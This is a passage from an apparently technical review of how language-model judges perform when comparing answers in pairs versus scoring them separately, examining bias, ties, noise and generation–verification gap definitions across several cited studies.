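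Writing evaluation criteria first can help about as much as keeping the answers apart. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote its own criteria for each instruction before comparing the replies, it reached 53.9%, almost the same as with PREPAIR, and combining the two methods gave 58.3%. Pairs may mislead a judge partly because it pays less attention to the question when it sees two answers together.

### How often a change of tone reverses the verdict

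In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the surface features of replies. They first recorded which of two MT-Bench replies each of four open-weight judges preferred. They then told OpenAI's o3-mini to make the losing reply more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten reply.

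| Change to the losing reply | Flips in direct comparison | Flips with separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The difference between the formats is large and appears in every judge, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. But the flip rates in direct comparison are suspiciously similar, given how different the three changes are. Many of the original replies came from old, weak models such as Alpaca-13B, so almost any rewrite by o3-mini might have improved them. The published rates lack a baseline of neutral paraphrases, which would show how many flips come from better writing in general.

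The two percentages also don't measure quite the same thing. In a direct comparison, the verdict flips as soon as the judge comes to favor the other reply, even slightly. With whole-number scores, a reply that starts one point behind has to gain two points to finish ahead, because a gain of one point only produces a tie, which doesn't count as a flip.

Rounding could make a judge look much less easily misled when it scores replies than when it compares them in pairs. Suppose a rewrite adds half a point to the weaker reply's underlying score in both formats, and the gap between the two replies is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.43 points. A judge that compares the underlying scores changes its choice in 35% of pairs. If it rounds both scores to whole numbers, the rewritten reply comes out ahead in only 8.7% of pairs, and never does if pairs that tied before the rewrite are excluded.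 The assumed numbers need some tuning to come this close to the published rates, but a judge equally swayed by tone in both formats could produce those rates.

Whether this happened depends on how Tripathi and colleagues handled the scores. They say they averaged the seven possible scores, weighted by probability, which should leave hardly any ties. But on another dataset, where both replies followed every instruction, they report ties in 85% to 93% of pairs when the replies were scored separately, and in 2% to 7% when they were compared directly. Tie rates as high as 85% suggest that the scores were rounded at some point. If the flip rates come from unrounded averages, coarse scores can't explain the difference.

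That other dataset provides better evidence that tone has little effect on scores. It has 400 prompts, each with three formatting requirements, such as the number of paragraphs or the keywords to include. A program can check these, so the answer key is objective. Tripathi and colleagues paired a reply that met all the requirements with one that broke one, two or three of them, then made the faulty reply more assertive. This made Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B much less accurate in direct comparison, especially when the faulty reply broke only one or two requirements. Their accuracy barely changed when they scored each reply separately.

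Rounding is a weaker explanation here. A scale coarse enough to hide every small difference should also have hidden a single broken requirement, but the better reply still scored higher. Perhaps a broken requirement moves the score further than a confident tone does, so that rounding removes the effect of the tone but not that of the broken requirement. For someone who only needs the right verdict, that is as good as a judge that ignores tone.

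Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring each answer separately when judging correctness. Their experiments support this for formatting requirements, but they did not test factual accuracy or reasoning. They also read the verdicts from the judges' probabilities, without letting the judges reason at length first.

### Differences that scores miss

Speech offers cleaner tests, because a researcher can change one property of a recording and nothing else. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models that judge speech quality, five of which could compare clips. When the researchers raised the volume of a clip by 6 decibels, all five preferred the louder version. On average, they chose it in 57.8% of comparisons, counting each tie as half. One of the five, SQ-LLM, had given the two versions identical scores.

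The two clips contained the same speech, so the difference in loudness had no bearing on quality. Direct comparison registered this difference where scores missed it, and an irrelevant cue decided the verdict. Greater sensitivity alone therefore doesn't make direct comparison the better method. Huo and colleagues say that pairs expose small differences and can make the wrong ones decisive.

SQ-LLM's scale may have been too coarse to record an effect of volume when it scored each clip alone, so the identical scores don't show that it ignored volume. Another model in the study, which scores clips on a continuous scale, gave louder clips no bonus but did mark down quieter ones. Coarse scores can therefore hide a bias in some judges, but they don't explain the whole difference between the formats.

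The same study separates length from content, which most work on text leaves tangled together. Huo and colleagues used text-to-speech systems to voice 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one more detailed, then lengthened the concise clips in other ways:

| Comparison | Average preference for the first clip |
|---|---|
| More detailed sentence against concise sentence | 71% |
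| More detailed sentence against concise sentence padded with silence to the same length | 70% |
| Concise sentence padded with silence against concise sentence | 41% |
| Concise sentence spoken twice against concise sentence | 46% |

The judges preferred clips with more content, not clips that merely lasted longer. Human listeners chose the more detailed sentence only 54.7% of the time, which in that sample was compatible with no preference. For text, this suggests that an apparent "length bias" may be a preference for detail, and padding an answer with repeated sentences might not trigger it. When the judges scored each clip separately, their scores showed no consistent preference for the detailed version. But for four of the five judges that gave scores, the scores changed significantly with the speaker's emotion, so judging one clip at a time doesn't remove the effect of every surface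 feature.

### Language shifts scores but cancels within a pair

A feature that two answers share can distort their scores without affecting the choice between them. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight judges, four of them reward models, score the same replies in 23 languages. On a five-point scale, average scores differed by about half a point between languages, and languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. GPT-4.1-mini, tested separately, showed a similar range.

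Using a single score threshold for all languages can produce very different acceptance rates. On a set of safety questions, one Skywork reward model accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. It still gave the better reply in a pair the higher score 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Adjusting for each language's average score cut the gap in acceptance rates between languages from 33 points to 12, averaged across the reward models.

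This is a weakness of absolute scores that a researcher who looked only at pairs would miss. But it is little evidence about the comparative trap, because no judge in the study saw two answers together. The study computes "pairwise accuracy" from separate scores for two replies in the same language, so a shift that affects both cancels out, just as a shift between problems does. This measure also counts ties as correct. It is less stable than the paper suggests, since one reward model fell from 97% on English chat pairs to 56% on Hebrew ones.

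If the two answers are in different languages, the shift no longer cancels out. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this for judgments of correctness, using right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. Seven judges compared an English answer with one in another language. The correct answer was in English in half of the conditions and in the other language in the rest. The researchers measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language.

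When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus-14B leaned towards the other language. How predictable the text was to the judge did not fully explain these preferences. Predictability correlated only modestly with the choice, at around 0.3 to 0.4 in magnitude, and language still made a difference after the researchers controlled for predictability.

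So a surface feature can mislead judges in pairs when the answer key is objective. The study doesn't show that the feature misleads them more in pairs than with separate scores, because its judges didn't also score the same answers separately. Earlier work on scores doesn't fully settle the question either. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite four studies in which judges gave lower scores to languages with less training text, the opposite of what Zhou, Resck and colleagues found.

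### Right and wrong answers of different lengths

When the answer key records human preferences, a judge's tendency to favor longer answers is not entirely a mistake, because length may be part of what people voted for. When the key records correctness, that tendency helps only if the correct answers happen to be longer, and they may not be. A full derivation is usually longer than a guess, but a solution that goes wrong may run longer than one that doesn't.

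How much harm it does depends on how well the judge can check the answer. Suppose the wrong answer is always longer and length is again worth one unit:

| Sensitivity d′ | Accuracy with no length preference | Accuracy with the preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 36.2% | 27.6 points |
| 1 | 76.0% | 50.0% | 26.0 points |
| 2 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 16.1 points |
| 3 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 points |

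A judge that can solve the problem itself is less likely to be misled by a polished wrong answer. GPT-4o's small loss on the adversarial pairs fits this, and recent reasoning models may lose even less on questions they can solve. The risk is greatest on questions near the limit of a judge's ability, which are the ones researchers most want to use to test whether verification is easier than generation.

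In JudgeBench, correct and incorrect answers have nearly the same average length, so a preference for long answers can't raise a judge's score by much. It could still lower the score, because the two answers in a pair can differ in length even when the averages match.

A direct test could follow the design that Zhou, Luo and colleagues used for language. The researcher would write a long and a short version of each right and each wrong answer, keeping the reasoning the same. They would then pair the long right answer with the short wrong one, and the short right answer with the long wrong one. The judge would compare the answers in each pair and also score every answer alone.

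Suppose direct comparison is 92.1% accurate when the right answer is longer and 50.0% accurate when it is shorter, while preferences derived from separate scores are 81.2% and 70.2% accurate. The formulas that separated position bias from sensitivity also work for length. They give a sensitivity (d′) of 1 for both formats, but a length preference of 1 unit in pairs and 0.25 from separate scores. The separate scores should be probability-weighted averages, or ties could again make a biased judge look neutral.

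## Does seeing two answers together help a model find the correct one?

A misplaced threshold, tied scores or a preference for long answers can all change the gap between formats, so the gap alone doesn't show whether seeing a second answer helps the judge check the first. To find that out, researchers need the judge to make the same choice between the same answers in both formats. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports a test that nearly does this, on 500 pairs of programs written for about 60 programming problems. In each pair, one program had passed a private set of tests and the other had failed. When the judge saw the programs separately, it correctly identified 96.4% of the correct ones and 62.2% of the wrong ones, and it was right about both programs in 59.2% of pairs. When it compared the two, it chose the correct program 86.2% of the time.

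Most of that 27-point difference comes from how ties are counted. In about 40% of pairs, the judge gave both programs the same verdict, nearly always accepting both. Counting these pairs as half right raises the score for separate verdicts to 79.3%, which is their balanced accuracy, and reduces the difference to 7 points. Those 7 points could arise without the judge seeing both programs together. Under the equal-variance normal model, the judge's separate verdicts give d′ = 2.1, and a judge with that sensitivity should pick the right program in about 93% of pairs. The 93% is based on a single point of the ROC curve, so it may well be too high, but these figures don't show that seeing both programs together gave the judge better evidence.

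### What a second answer could add

A second answer can show the judge where to look for an error. In the counting problem, attempts A and C both start with 25 multiples of 4 plus 16 multiples of 6, but A subtracts the 8 multiples of 12 and C subtracts the 4 multiples of 24. A judge reading C alone has no reason to doubt one step more than another. A judge who also sees A can tell that the two differ only in the subtraction, and can check whether a number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by 24. It need not be, since 12 is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24.

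The other answer also gives the judge an alternative to test. In one programming problem from V1, the study by Singh and colleagues, a program that tried every combination worked on small inputs but was too slow for large ones. The judge gave this program 10 out of 10 when scoring it alone. A faster program next to it gives the judge a reason to consider speed, which it might otherwise overlook. A second answer can also serve as a reference point for scoring, because even a judge without a clear standard for a 7 can decide which of two answers deserves a higher score.

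Seeing two answers together does not always help. Both may contain the same error, and the judge can then mistake their agreement for confirmation. This matters in best-of-n selection, where most pairs may contain no right answer. If one of sixteen attempts is right, 105 of the 120 possible pairs have two wrong answers. The judge may also read each answer less carefully when it has two to assess, as Jeong and colleagues' experiment with separate analyses suggested.

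### A tournament between a model's own answers

In V1, a model writes 8 or 16 answers to a problem, judges them itself and returns one. It rates each answer from 1 to 10, whether it sees the answers separately or in pairs. With separate scoring, the system keeps the answer with the highest rating. In a pair, the answer with the higher rating wins.

Singh and colleagues give clear wins more weight than narrow ones. The weight of a comparison is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1. Each answer's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, if an answer wins one comparison 9 to 3, loses another 6 to 7 and ties a third, the weights are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.10, and its score is 0.82. If every comparison counted equally, its score would be 0.5.

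For sixteen answers, the tournament makes only 16, 32 or 48 comparisons. If there are enough comparisons, every answer is first compared with at least two others. The tournament then pairs answers with similar records, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does with players, because comparing closely matched answers should reveal the most about the ranking.

The main experiments used two sizes of GPT-OSS and two versions of Qwen3-4B on sets of programming problems and on two maths competitions, AIME and HMMT. These were the gains over separate scoring with sixteen answers per problem:

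| Benchmark | Problems | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 279 | 8.6 points | 4.3 points |
| CodeContests | 165 | 7.3 points | 6.7 points |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 10.0 points | 6.7 points |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 10%" is the HMMT result, and it amounts to three problems. The programming gains are better evidence because they cover between 11 and 24 problems each and all favor pairs. When choosing among eight proposed fixes for real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 33.3% of 300 issues by comparing pairs, compared with 28.3% using separate scores and 26.3% when the system took the first fix. The judge was given only the bug description and the proposed changes, and couldn't run anything.

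The paper's opening chart shows how often each format selects a right answer, but it covers only problems where the model produced both right and wrong answers. This is a sensible way to test a judge, because selection makes no difference on the other problems, but the gain for a user across all problems is smaller. If 40% of problems have mixed answers, a 20-point gain on those raises overall accuracy by 8 points. The paper also reports a 23.7-point gain on hard problems, from 40.2% to 63.9%, but this compares the tournament with a single unselected attempt, so it includes any gain that other forms of judging would also have produced.

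### Were the two formats on equal terms?

Singh and colleagues conclude that, when both formats use the same rating scale, any remaining difference comes from the pairwise structure. But the formats also differ in how often the judge reads each answer. Scoring 16 answers separately takes 16 calls, and the judge reads each answer once. The largest tournament takes 48 calls, and the judge reads each answer six times on average.

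Repeated reading can raise accuracy on its own. If a judge with d′ = 1 made independent errors on every reading, averaging six scores per answer would raise the accuracy of the preferences derived from its scores from 76.0% to 95.8%. Real judges mostly repeat their errors, so the true gain would be much smaller. In Landesberg's chat data, averaging five scores raised accuracy by only 3 points.

The paper compares the formats at an equal number of calls, counting both those that generate answers and those that judge them. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% across the programming benchmarks with pairwise comparisons and about 33% with separate scores. The pairwise method used 16 calls to generate answers and 48 to compare them, while the separate method used 32 to generate answers and 32 to score each one once.

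That is a reasonable question for someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of format. Extra answers are of little use to a judge that gives most of them the same high score. A stronger baseline would score the original sixteen answers three times each, which also takes 64 calls in total. How to divide a budget is a separate problem. In simulations on programming problems, *OpenDeepThink* found that the best number of answers grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.6. Doubling the budget would then mean about 50% more answers and 30% more comparisons per answer.

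Ties were another disadvantage for separate scoring. When several answers shared the top score, the system chose the one with the lowest index, meaning the one that came earliest in the list. The appendix to V1 shows what this did in three problems:

| Right answers among 16 | Answers tied at 10 out of 10 | Separate scoring chose | Chance of a right choice with random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
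| 14 | 15 | A wrong answer | 93% |
| 4 | 12 | A wrong answer | 25% |
| 1 | 16 | The right answer | 6% |

The tournament chose correctly in the top two cases and wrongly in the last. The tie rule therefore happened to hurt separate scoring in one case and help it a lot in another. It shouldn't favour either format on average, because the model samples its answers independently and their order is unrelated to which are right. But it adds noise, and it means separate scoring often returns something close to a random attempt. This fits the bug-fixing result, where separate scoring was only 2 points better than taking the first fix. Asking for several scores, or using the model's probabilities, might break many of these ties without showing the judge a second answer.

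Some failures of separate scoring did not come from ties. On a problem with one right answer, the judge gave that answer 8 and a wrong one 10 when scoring them separately, but the tournament ranked the right one first. In another case, two fixes for a plotting library added the same line of code, but one indented it incorrectly and didn't work. Separate scoring chose the faulty fix, while the tournament chose the working one. Such a small difference should be easier to spot when the two texts are side by side.

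Comparing answers in pairs also caused errors. For one bug in Django, a web framework, separate scoring chose a short fix that worked, while the tournament chose a longer one that changed two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that the complicated fix looked more thorough next to the short one. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common either effect is.

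Position bias could also affect the results. In the published algorithm, the Swiss rounds always present the answer with the better record as Solution A, so a judge that prefers whichever answer comes first would tend to keep the current leader ahead. The code may shuffle the answers before showing them, but the paper doesn't describe running each pair in both orders.

The benefit of choosing close rivals is also uncertain. On LiveCodeBench-v6, GPT-OSS-20B reached 76.3% with the Swiss system and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared V1 with random pairing using the same model and found that variance fell faster with random pairs as the number of calls grew, both on that benchmark and on HMMT. V1's accuracy on LiveCodeBench-v6 also levelled off as the budget increased. The advantage of pairs over separate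 scores doesn't depend on the Swiss system, but more comparisons evidently don't keep adding information.

### Other tests on code and proofs

Comparison mostly does better in other selection experiments. In the 2026 paper *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, a judge compares two solutions on several aspects, a vote across the aspects decides the winner, and a knockout tournament selects one of eight solutions. The closest alternative tested uses a yes/no approval on each aspect of each solution. The tournament outperformed yes/no approvals, a reward model and majority voting in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject.

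A knockout among eight solutions has seven matches, so if each match runs in only one order, it needs about as many calls per aspect as eight yes/no checks. This makes its advantage harder to attribute to extra calls than V1's. But the advantage may have other causes, since the judge reads fourteen solutions, counting repeats, instead of eight, and yes/no approvals can easily tie.

Mathematical proofs are a harder test because many have no final answer for a judge to check or a majority vote to count. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collects more than 5,000 proofs written by language models, each marked right or wrong by a person. Standard methods of selecting among several proofs raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and a method that ranked the proofs reached 47%. This 11-point advantage is large, and human marks make it more convincing than agreement with another model would.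 But the comparison is between complete selection methods, so differences in model calls or tie-breaking could account for part of the advantage.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 judges could assess new code, code repairs and tests for code. Pairwise comparison again beat separate scores, although changing the order of two answers could shift accuracy substantially. The results were much weaker in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025). When judging translations between programming languages, the two best methods chose correctly in about 65% of pairs, and most of the others were below 50%. When judging newly written code, even the best struggled to reach 50%, and reversing the order often changed the verdict. Methods that did well with separate scores tended to do well with pairs too, so comparison didn't make up for a weak method. The judges included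 GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, both from 2024, and recent reasoning models may do much better.

### Does a second answer improve the ratings themselves?

In selection experiments, pairwise judging can outperform scoring just because it breaks ties. A test that compares every rating with a reference rating avoids this problem. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had eight models rate chatbot replies in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5 on how well they matched what a native speaker would write. In the pairwise format, the model read two replies and rated each one. It did not name a winner, so the researchers inferred its preference from the two ratings.

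They measured the ratings by Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible ratings. They also measured how often the ratings gave the same win, loss or tie as the human ratings. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| What the judge read | Macro-F1 of the ratings | Accuracy of the resulting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 26.5% | 41.5% |
| One reply and three rated examples | 30.6% | 41.7% |
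| Two replies | 35.9% | 56.8% |

Every model rated replies more accurately when it saw two together. The largest improvement in Macro-F1 was 12.4 points, for Qwen3-4B, and the smallest was 6.3, for GPT-4.1. An unrated second reply helped more than three rated examples did. It also partly replaced the written rating guidelines, which improved Macro-F1 by 4.3 points on average when the model saw one reply but by only about 1 point when it saw two. Both results fit the idea that a second reply gives the model a reference point for its ratings.

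The human raters whose scores served as the answer key also saw the two replies together. If a rater gives a decent reply a 3 because the one next to it is excellent, a judge shown only the decent reply lacks the context for that score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the judge the same context as the raters. Measuring how much would require human ratings made one reply at a time. The qualities rated were also mostly fluency and tone. On local factual accuracy, the quality closest to correctness, Qwen3-4B reached only 22.5% even when shown both replies.

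### Is direct comparison 4.5 times less noisy?

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, claim that direct comparison reduces a judge's noise by a factor of 4.5. They had experts mark 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, then had Qwen3-14B rate the pieces separately and compare them in pairs. They correctly state that direct comparison is better when its noise is less than √2 times the noise in a single score, because a preference derived from two separate scores combines the errors of both.

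The trouble lies in the estimates. To express the judge's noise in the experts' units, the researchers divided it by the slope relating the judge's scores to the experts' marks:

ranking noise from separate scores = √2 × 0.707 / 0.028 ≈ 36

The judge's score rose by only 0.028 points for each extra point from the experts, and the experts' marks explained 0.3% of the variation in the judge's scores. With 1,086 pieces, this slope is less than two standard errors from zero, so the noise could plausibly be 17 or infinite. The ratio of 4.5 is therefore uncertain too.

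For direct comparison, the researchers worked backwards from accuracy. If the judge is right 55.1% of the time when two pieces differ by one mark, its noise is 7.85, because Φ(1/7.85) = 55.1%. Turning both noise estimates into accuracies makes them easier to compare:

| Difference in expert marks | Pairs | Direct comparison: noise | Direct comparison: accuracy | Accuracy implied by noise of 35.65 |
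|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 7.85 | 55.1% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 209 | 5.80 | 63.5% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 125 | 8.13 | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| 4 | 53 | 25.53 | 56.2% | 54.5% |

The 4.5-fold reduction comes from the top row alone, where it amounts to 4 points of accuracy. The same calculation for the bottom row gives a ratio of 1.4. Direct comparison was also less accurate when the pieces differed by four marks, which a fixed amount of noise can't explain, though 53 pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

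Another problem is that the 0.707 in the formula seems to describe averages over the five scores for each piece, whereas the estimate for pairs treats every comparison separately. The 0.707 can't be the noise of a single score, because single scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2. The mismatch would favour separate scoring, so correcting it might make the ratio larger. Zhao and colleagues could have avoided these problems by checking how often the better piece in each of their pairs had received the higher score. Their results suggest that this judge's separate scores were nearly useless for creative writing and that its comparisons were slightly better than guessing. They don't establish a general factor for how much noise pairs remove, and creative writing has no correct answer for a judge to find.

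### Training on pairs for a judge that sees one answer

A judge that must assess answers one at a time might still learn from pairs during training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* tests this with Qwen3-8B and six yes/no questions, including whether an answer is correct. For each labelled answer in the training data, another model wrote an answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. A third model checked each pair in both orders. The researchers trained the judge on single answers, pairs, or both, and always tested it on single answers.

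| Training | Average over six questions (Macro-F1) | Correctness (Macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| Single answers | 87.9% | 94.5% |
| Pairs | 75.9% | 81.6% |
| Two trained judges, merged | 86.6% | 91.9% |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4% | 97.7% |

Training on pairs alone barely helped, because a judge can learn to rank two answers without learning the threshold an answer must meet to pass. Adding pairs to single-answer training improved results by 2.5 points on average. The paper attributes this gain to the two answers differing mainly in what decides the label, which helps the judge learn the right feature. It also argues mathematically that joint training can use the pairs where they are informative and rely on single answers for the rest. Merging two separately trained judges instead shifts everything towards the pairwise judge by the same proportion.

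The experiment doesn't show whether the judge benefited from seeing the answers together or from seeing more of them. Joint training used almost twice as many examples, and the extra ones contained newly written answers. Training on those answers one at a time, each with its own label, would distinguish these explanations.

The correctness result needs particular caution because its data include a right and a wrong answer to each question, and one can be in the training set while the other is in the test set. A newly written wrong answer could closely resemble the wrong answer in the test set. This may have helped joint training more than the alternatives.

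Singh and colleagues also trained a model to solve programming problems while judging its own answers. When it used pairs in both training and selection, it did about 7 points better than a model that used separate scores in both. Since the formats changed at both stages, this doesn't show that training on pairs produces a better judge of single answers. But the training reward required more than a correct ranking, because the judge got no reward for an answer unless it rated a right answer near the top of the scale or a wrong one near the bottom. Some pairs also contained two right answers, so the judge couldn't rely on one being wrong.

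### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would use the same answers in both formats and include problems with few right answers, so that the judge also meets pairs in which both are wrong. It would also have to decide what counts as equal effort. For sixteen answers, the options are:

| Method | Calls to the judge | Times the judge reads each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate scores per answer | 48 | 3 |
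| 48 comparisons | 48 | 6 |
| Six separate scores per answer | 96 | 6 |

The researcher would average each answer's separate scores. If pairwise judgments beat the average of three scores per answer but not six, they are an efficient way to have the judge read the answers more often. If they also beat the average of six, the judge probably benefits from seeing two answers together.

Even with equal numbers of calls, a judge with the same reasoning limit in both formats has half as much space for each answer in a pair. The researcher should therefore report how much the judge writes about each answer and repeat the test with a larger limit for pairs. Each pair should appear in both orders, and both should count towards the 48 comparisons. In either format, answers that tie for the top score should split the credit equally.

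One more condition would separate the effect of seeing two answers from the effect of choosing between them. The judge would see both answers but rate only one, with the same instructions and scale as when it sees that answer alone. If its ratings become more accurate, seeing the other answer helped. If they don't, and the judge still does better when it has to choose, the advantage comes from choosing an answer instead of rating one.

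## What happens to a generation–verification gap when the format changes?

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them, so anything that changes a judge's measured accuracy also changes the gap. Researchers use the term for several quantities, however, and a better judge makes some of them larger and others smaller.

### Three definitions

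The simplest definition is a subtraction:

gap = verification accuracy − generation accuracy

A positive gap, which is meant to show that a model checks answers better than it solves problems, can also arise because the two accuracies have different chance levels. Guessing solves almost no open-ended problems but gets 50% on a balanced set of yes/no checks. A model that solves 30% of problems and judges by flipping a coin would have a gap of +20 points.

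Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use the judge as a filter instead. The model writes many answers to each problem, judges them, and discards the ones it rates poorly:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

A larger gap again means better verification, but a judge that flips a coin now gets a gap of zero because it discards right and wrong answers at the same rate.

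Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure what the judge misses. Their system, Weaver, combines the scores of many imperfect judges to select one of K answers to each problem:

gap = share of problems with at least one right answer − share where the judge selects a right one

A larger gap now means worse verification, and a perfect judge has a gap of zero.

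When the judge selects a single answer, its gain over a random pick plus the gap it leaves, in Weaver's sense, equals the share of problems with at least one right answer minus the accuracy of a random pick. This total doesn't depend on the judge, so any gain reduces the gap by the same amount. That is why Saad-Falcon and colleagues can report 14.5% both as Weaver's average improvement over taking the first answer, for 70-billion-parameter models, and as the amount by which it shrinks the gap.

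Weaver's gap also depends on the number of answers. If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being correct, picking one at random leaves a gap of 21 percentage points with two answers per problem and 29 with four.

### One model with several gaps

Suppose a model solves 70% of problems and judges answers with d′ = 1. Subtracting generation accuracy from verification accuracy gives three different gaps:

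| Format and scoring rule | Verification accuracy | Gap | d′ needed for a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checks, unbiased threshold | 69.1% | −1 point | 1.05 |
| Pairs, averaged over both orders | 76.0% | +6 points | 0.74 |
| Pairs, right in two independent trials | 57.8% | −12 points | 1.39 |

Depending on the format, the same model appears to verify answers about as well as it solves problems, somewhat better, or much worse. Any model that solves 70% of problems and has a d′ between 0.74 and 1.05 would have a positive gap in pairwise judgments and a negative one in yes/no judgments.

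The other definitions also give different numbers. Suppose the model writes two answers to each problem and all problems are equally hard for it. Both answers are right for 49% of problems, exactly one is right for 42%, and neither is right for 9%. The judge can accept or reject each answer, with ties broken at random, or it can compare the evidence for the two directly.

| Definition | Yes/no verdicts | Pairwise comparison |
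|---|---|---|
| Verification accuracy minus generation accuracy | −1 | +6 |
| Accuracy gained by selecting an answer | +8 | +11 |
| Right answers available but not selected | 13 | 10 |

Switching from yes/no verdicts to pairwise judgments raises the gap by 7 points under the first definition and by 3 under the second, but lowers it by 3 under Weaver's definition.

The threshold has a particularly large effect on the gain from filtering. For the answers to one problem, this gain is:

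gap = p(1 − p)(H − F) / A

Here p is the share of answers that are right, H and F are the hit rate and false acceptance rate, and A is the share of answers the judge accepts. A lenient and a strict version of the same judge, with thresholds one unit below and one unit above the unbiased one, both have a balanced accuracy of 62.1%. Subtracting p gives both a gap of −8 points. When used as filters, the lenient version keeps 86% of answers and raises the share that are right by 6 points, while the strict version keeps 24% and raises it by 22.

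The formula also limits the gain from any judge. If all the answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, p(1 − p) is zero and filtering produces no gain. A small gain can mean that the judge is weak or that the answers to each problem rarely differ in correctness.

### Four formats on the same maths answers

Song and colleagues compared formats on the roughly 1,300 test questions in GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once in every pointwise format. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompts included worked examples.

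The researchers used four formats, each with its own rule for filtering:

- **Correctness probability.** The model chooses between the words "Correct" and "Incorrect" without reasoning first, and the probability of "Correct" is the score. The filter keeps the top fifth of answers to each problem.
- **Written yes/no check.** The model writes a short justification and a verdict. The filter keeps every answer it calls correct.
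- **Written score.** The model writes a justification and a score from 1 to 10. The filter keeps answers that score at least 8.
- **Tournament.** The model compares answers in pairs, and the loser drops out. Five rounds leave one answer in 32.

These were the results for Qwen-2, in percentage points:

| Model size (parameters) | Share of answers right | Correctness probability | Written yes/no | Written score | Tournament |
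|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 3.39 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 5.27 | 1.26 | 2.78 | 1.29 |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 4.66 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 3.86 |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.38 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 2.20 |

The format changes both the size of the gap and its trend across model sizes. The largest model gains the least from checking its own answers when the check uses correctness probability, but the most when it uses written yes/no judgments.

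Random noise may explain part of this. A written verdict is a single random draw, unlike the correctness probability. When Song and colleagues drew 64 verdicts on each of a set of answers, the larger models almost always gave the same verdict each time. If small models are less consistent, a single written verdict would understate their verification ability the most. The largest model also has less to gain from any filter, because it already gets 82% of its answers right.

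The filters also differ in strictness, and this alone can change the sign of a gap. For the smallest Qwen-2 model, the researchers applied four thresholds to the same correctness probabilities:

| Answers kept | Gap |
|---|---|
| Top 30% for each problem | +4.59 |
| Top 20% for each problem | +3.39 |
| Probability of at least 0.7 | +3.81 |
| Probability of at least 0.8 | −6.59 |

The range is 11 points, over three times the difference between the formats for this model. The sudden drop in the last row might come from problems where no answer reached the threshold, if these counted as failures. Song and colleagues say they report the thresholds that worked best. This gives correctness probability an advantage over written yes/no checks, which have no threshold to tune.

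One of the paper's main conclusions is that small models can't improve themselves this way. The paper lists the smallest Qwen-2 model among those with gaps of zero or below for nearly every method, but seven of the eight gaps it publishes for that model are positive. The conclusion fits the results for the written formats, where the gaps are under 1 point, but not the results for correctness probability.

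In other models, the gap changes sign in both directions. Qwen-1.5 14B had a gap of −5.6 with correctness probability, meaning that the answers it was most confident about were right less often than its average answer. Its gap was +1.8 with written yes/no checks and +3.2 in the tournament. For Llama-3.1 70B, the gap fell from +6.8 with correctness probability to +3.3 with yes/no checks and −0.4 in the tournament.

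### Dividing by the room for improvement

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only 1 percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each problem's gain by the largest gain possible and then averages over problems. If filtering raises the share of right answers on a problem from 50% to 75%, the relative gap for that problem is 50%. They find that the relative gap rises steadily with training compute for suitable formats, such as the written score.

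The published relative gaps are hard to compare between formats because they seem to use two different formulas. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the published gap is 20.2% with written yes/no checks and 13.0% with correctness probability. The 13.0% is the overall gain divided by the overall room for improvement (2.38/18.31). The same calculation for written yes/no checks gives 13.7%, which reduces the difference between the formats from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7. With this formula, the relative gap for written scores still rises with model size, at 0.9%, 5.4%, 8.4% and 11.4% from the smallest model to the largest.

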